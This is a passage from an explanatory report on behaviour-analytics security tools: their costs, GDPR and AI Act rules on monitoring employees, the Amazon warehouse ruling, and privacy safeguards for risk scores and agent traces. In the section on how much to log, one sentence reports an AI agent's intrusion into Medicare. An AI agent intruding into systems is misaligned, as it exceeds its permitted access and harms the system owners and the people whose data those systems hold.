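Computing is a small part of the cost in Canale's simulation. The detectors processed about 420,000 log entries a day for roughly a hundredth of a cent. Calls to Gemini 4 in the complete system cost about $1 a day. A dedicated graphics processor for the smaller local model would have cost about $95 a day, which makes sense only if the company has many more alerts or can't send its data outside. These figures cover only computing, not the price of a commercial product.

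Storage depends on how much the company logs and how long it keeps the logs. If each entry is one kilobyte, the simulated company's 200 employees and their systems produce about 75 gigabytes in 180 days. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 employees would need about 3.7 terabytes, not counting backups. A shorter history costs less to store but makes more yearly or seasonal work look new.

Staff are likely to be the largest cost for a small company. They have to keep the list of devices and their owners up to date, adjust rules, approve changes to baselines and check a sample of the alerts the model has closed. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that detection still needs a person.

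Maintaining the system can take more time than it saves. In an invented example, a company loses an hour a day if the system saves analysts two hours on false alarms but takes an engineer three hours to maintain. A company five times the size might save ten hours a day and need only five hours of maintenance. A company can get its own figures by recording how long its staff spend on false alarms and maintenance before and after it installs the software.

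## What does the law allow when the data describe employees?

A baseline that can reveal a thief using a payroll clerk's account may also show when she starts work, how many files she opens and how long she pauses between them. Her manager could use it to rank her against her colleagues, because the security system's peer group already places her with people who have similar jobs. If she works through an AI agent, the agent's trace may contain her requests in her own words.

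European law lets employers monitor accounts for security, but it limits what data they collect, how long they keep it and what else they do with it. Most US employers face far fewer limits.

### A legal basis for monitoring

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. The clerk's baseline and risk score are therefore her personal data, and so are an agent's records if they reveal what she asked it to do.

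Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using such data. Consent is rarely suitable at work, because an employee may be afraid to refuse. Private companies usually rely on "legitimate interests". The company needs a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the employee's rights must not outweigh it. Under the regulation's introductory text, network security counts as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate".

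A company therefore has to justify each type of data it collects. It can easily justify recording the countries the clerk logs in from, since a login from a new country is a standard sign of a stolen password. Recording every pause in her typing would be harder to defend. The company must also tell her what it collects, why and for how long.

EU countries can add their own rules for the workplace. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and a company that has one generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

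### From security to appraisal

Under Article 5, a company that collects data for one purpose can't reuse them for an incompatible one. To decide whether two purposes are compatible, it must consider how closely they are linked, what employees would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people.

If someone uses the clerk's account to send the supplier list to a competitor, searching the logs to find out whether she did it fits the original purpose of collecting them. Using the payroll team's download counts to set their bonuses probably doesn't fit that purpose, because the team would not expect it and could lose money. Risk scores would also be poor evidence of performance because they measure unusual activity, and a clerk who takes over a sick colleague's work could have the highest score in the team.

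Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. EU regulators list nine warning signs in their guidance and generally expect an assessment if two apply. UEBA usually shows at least two, because it monitors people systematically and the regulators treat employees as vulnerable because their employer has power over them.

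### Decisions based on a score

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It would probably cover suspending the clerk without pay because her risk score passed a limit, but probably not locking her account until she phones the help desk.

Having a manager sign off the decision may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By the same reasoning, a risk score could be an automated decision if managers routinely dismissed whoever scored highest.

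*Décisions automatisées*, a page from CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, applied these rules to detailed records of people's work when it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each worker used a scanner that recorded tasks such as shelving and packing. Amazon used the data to measure each worker's productivity, quality of work and periods of inactivity.

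CNIL objected to three of the indicators in particular, finding that they put workers under "continuous pressure" and could require them to justify even a short interruption. Amazon argued that a long pause could mean a technical fault, a worker who needed help or an unauthorised break. It also said supervisors couldn't personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

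Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025 that all three indicators were lawful. The trade publication PPC Land describes the court's reasons.

| Indicator | What it recorded | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | It helped to find storage errors and did not set a working speed |
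| Idle time | More than ten minutes without a scan | It ignored shorter pauses and did not govern legal breaks |
| Latency | Short interruptions around breaks | It covered only a limited part of the day |

But Amazon lost on retention. It had kept all the indicators for every worker for 31 days, and supervisors could look up the raw data as well as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. CNIL had argued that weekly totals would be enough for appraisals and training. The court agreed that Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for the full period. The court reduced the fine to €15 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings.

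The ruling suggests that a company can lose a case over how long it keeps data even when the court accepts what the company measures. It doesn't make 31 days a legal maximum, and a security team could justify a longer period by showing that a particular test needed it. The ruling also doesn't settle how courts elsewhere will treat UEBA, because it concerned productivity and the Council of State declined to refer the questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

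### When a security tool becomes "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category in Annex III covers systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour, or "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. The table shows how that wording applies to four uses of security software.

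| Use | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule flags any login from a blocked country | Outside the Act, because people wrote the whole rule |
| A learned baseline checks whether a thief is using an account | Probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to identify an intruder |
| An insider-risk score ranks employees for investigation | Uncertain, because it evaluates employees' behaviour |
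| Managers use the score in appraisals | High-risk |

There are reasonable arguments for and against placing insider-risk scores in the Act's high-risk employment category. A vendor could argue that the category is about managing staff, while its product protects data. But the Act's introductory text excludes certain cybersecurity tools from the biometrics and critical infrastructure categories, and it has no similar exclusion for employment. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which UEBA does. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which may clarify the question.

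A system's intended purpose depends partly on the vendor's instructions and advertising. A vendor that promotes its security product as a way to find unproductive staff will struggle to avoid the high-risk label. If an employer uses an ordinary security tool for that purpose, it can take on a provider's legal duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers AI used in employment. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

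From December 2027, an employer will have to assign trained people to oversee any high-risk system it uses, and will have to tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. The employer must also keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise.

The delay doesn't affect the GDPR or the AI Act's existing ban on using biometric data to infer employees' emotions, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An insider-threat product that tried to detect anger from an employee's voice or typing rhythm would probably be illegal already.

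### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers employees' data. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but employers can usually monitor their own systems if staff have consented, often by signing a computer-use policy. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of email, phone and internet monitoring. California gives employees of larger companies rights over their data, including the right to see it.

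Most other states have no general ban on reusing security data, such as risk scores, in appraisals, although discrimination law still applies. A company with staff in both the US and Europe can't simply use its American settings in Europe, because the GDPR protects its employees there wherever the software runs.

### How much should a company log?

Security teams have good reasons to want to log broadly and keep the records for a long time. Nobody knows in advance which record will reveal an attack, and detection can get much worse when one source is missing, as Canale found after removing the server records. Attacks can also take a long time to discover. OpenAI learned of its agent's intrusion into Medicare at least six weeks after it happened. A company that deleted everything after 31 days would have lost the evidence by then.

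Employees can reply that almost all of this data describes people who have done nothing wrong, and that even an accurate detector will flag some of them every day. Some people are also more likely to look unusual, such as a parent who works late after the children are asleep or a disabled employee who uses assistive software. They may then have to explain private circumstances to an investigator.

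The security team's argument justifies keeping the records that its detectors and investigators use, but not letting managers read them. So the two sides' interests conflict less over collection than it might seem, as long as the company controls who can see the data and deletes what it no longer needs.

### Private requests in an agent's trace

Agent traces are more intrusive than login records because people tell an agent things they would never put in a file name. Suppose the clerk asks an assistant to move her meetings because she has chemotherapy on Tuesdays. The trace now contains health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. If the agent searches her mailbox, the trace may also include messages from colleagues and customers who have never used the agent.

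An employer may not be entitled to read everything on a work account. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages to his fiancée and brother on an account meant for customers. Among other faults, the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

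Deleting the content of every trace would protect employees but weaken detection, since Zavrak's detectors did much worse with call patterns alone. A company could instead have software read the content as it arrives and keep only a few results, such as the type of task and the domain of any email recipient. It could encrypt the full text, delete it after a short period and let an analyst open it only to investigate a specific alert. Embeddings need protection too, because they represent the meaning of the text.

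### Scores without names

Pseudonymisation replaces a person's name with a code, so analysts can rank accounts without knowing whose they are. Anyone with the staff list could reverse a plain hash of the username by hashing every name and looking for a match. A keyed hash also requires a secret key, which the company can give to a privacy officer outside the SOC. The clerk's username always produces the same code, so the software can still build her baseline.

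The data remain personal under the GDPR as long as the company can link the code to the employee. Other details can also identify someone. If a company has only one lawyer, the label "legal department" reveals whose account it is.

The protection also depends on how often analysts ask for names. If they ask whenever an alert fires, and false alarms fall on harmless employees at random, a false positive rate of 1% a day would lead them to identify about 92% of employees at least once in 250 working days. At 0.1%, they would identify about 22%. Analysts would do better to look for a harmless explanation first, and request the name only when they need to phone the person or block the account. A second person could approve each request and record the reason.

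### Deleting data and keeping managers out

A company could reasonably delete the data for each test when the detector's time window for that test ends, such as after 180 days for Sentinel's test of the first use of a resource. A moving average needs even less data, because the software can update it using only the previous average and the latest value. If investigators need the original logs for longer, the company can store them separately and require approval to open them.

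Managers don't need access to individual scores. If IT managers want to know which programs a department uses, the security team can give them totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. If an investigation confirms that an employee stole data, the team can give human resources the evidence for that case without her complete history or her colleagues' scores.

The company also has to control access within the security team. Among other faults, CNIL found that Amazon had poorly protected its warehouses' video surveillance software, and Amazon didn't contest this finding. Several people shared one account with a weak password, which made it harder to tell who had viewed the footage. If each analyst has a separate account, the company can record every search of an employee's profile and have someone outside the team check that each search had a reason.
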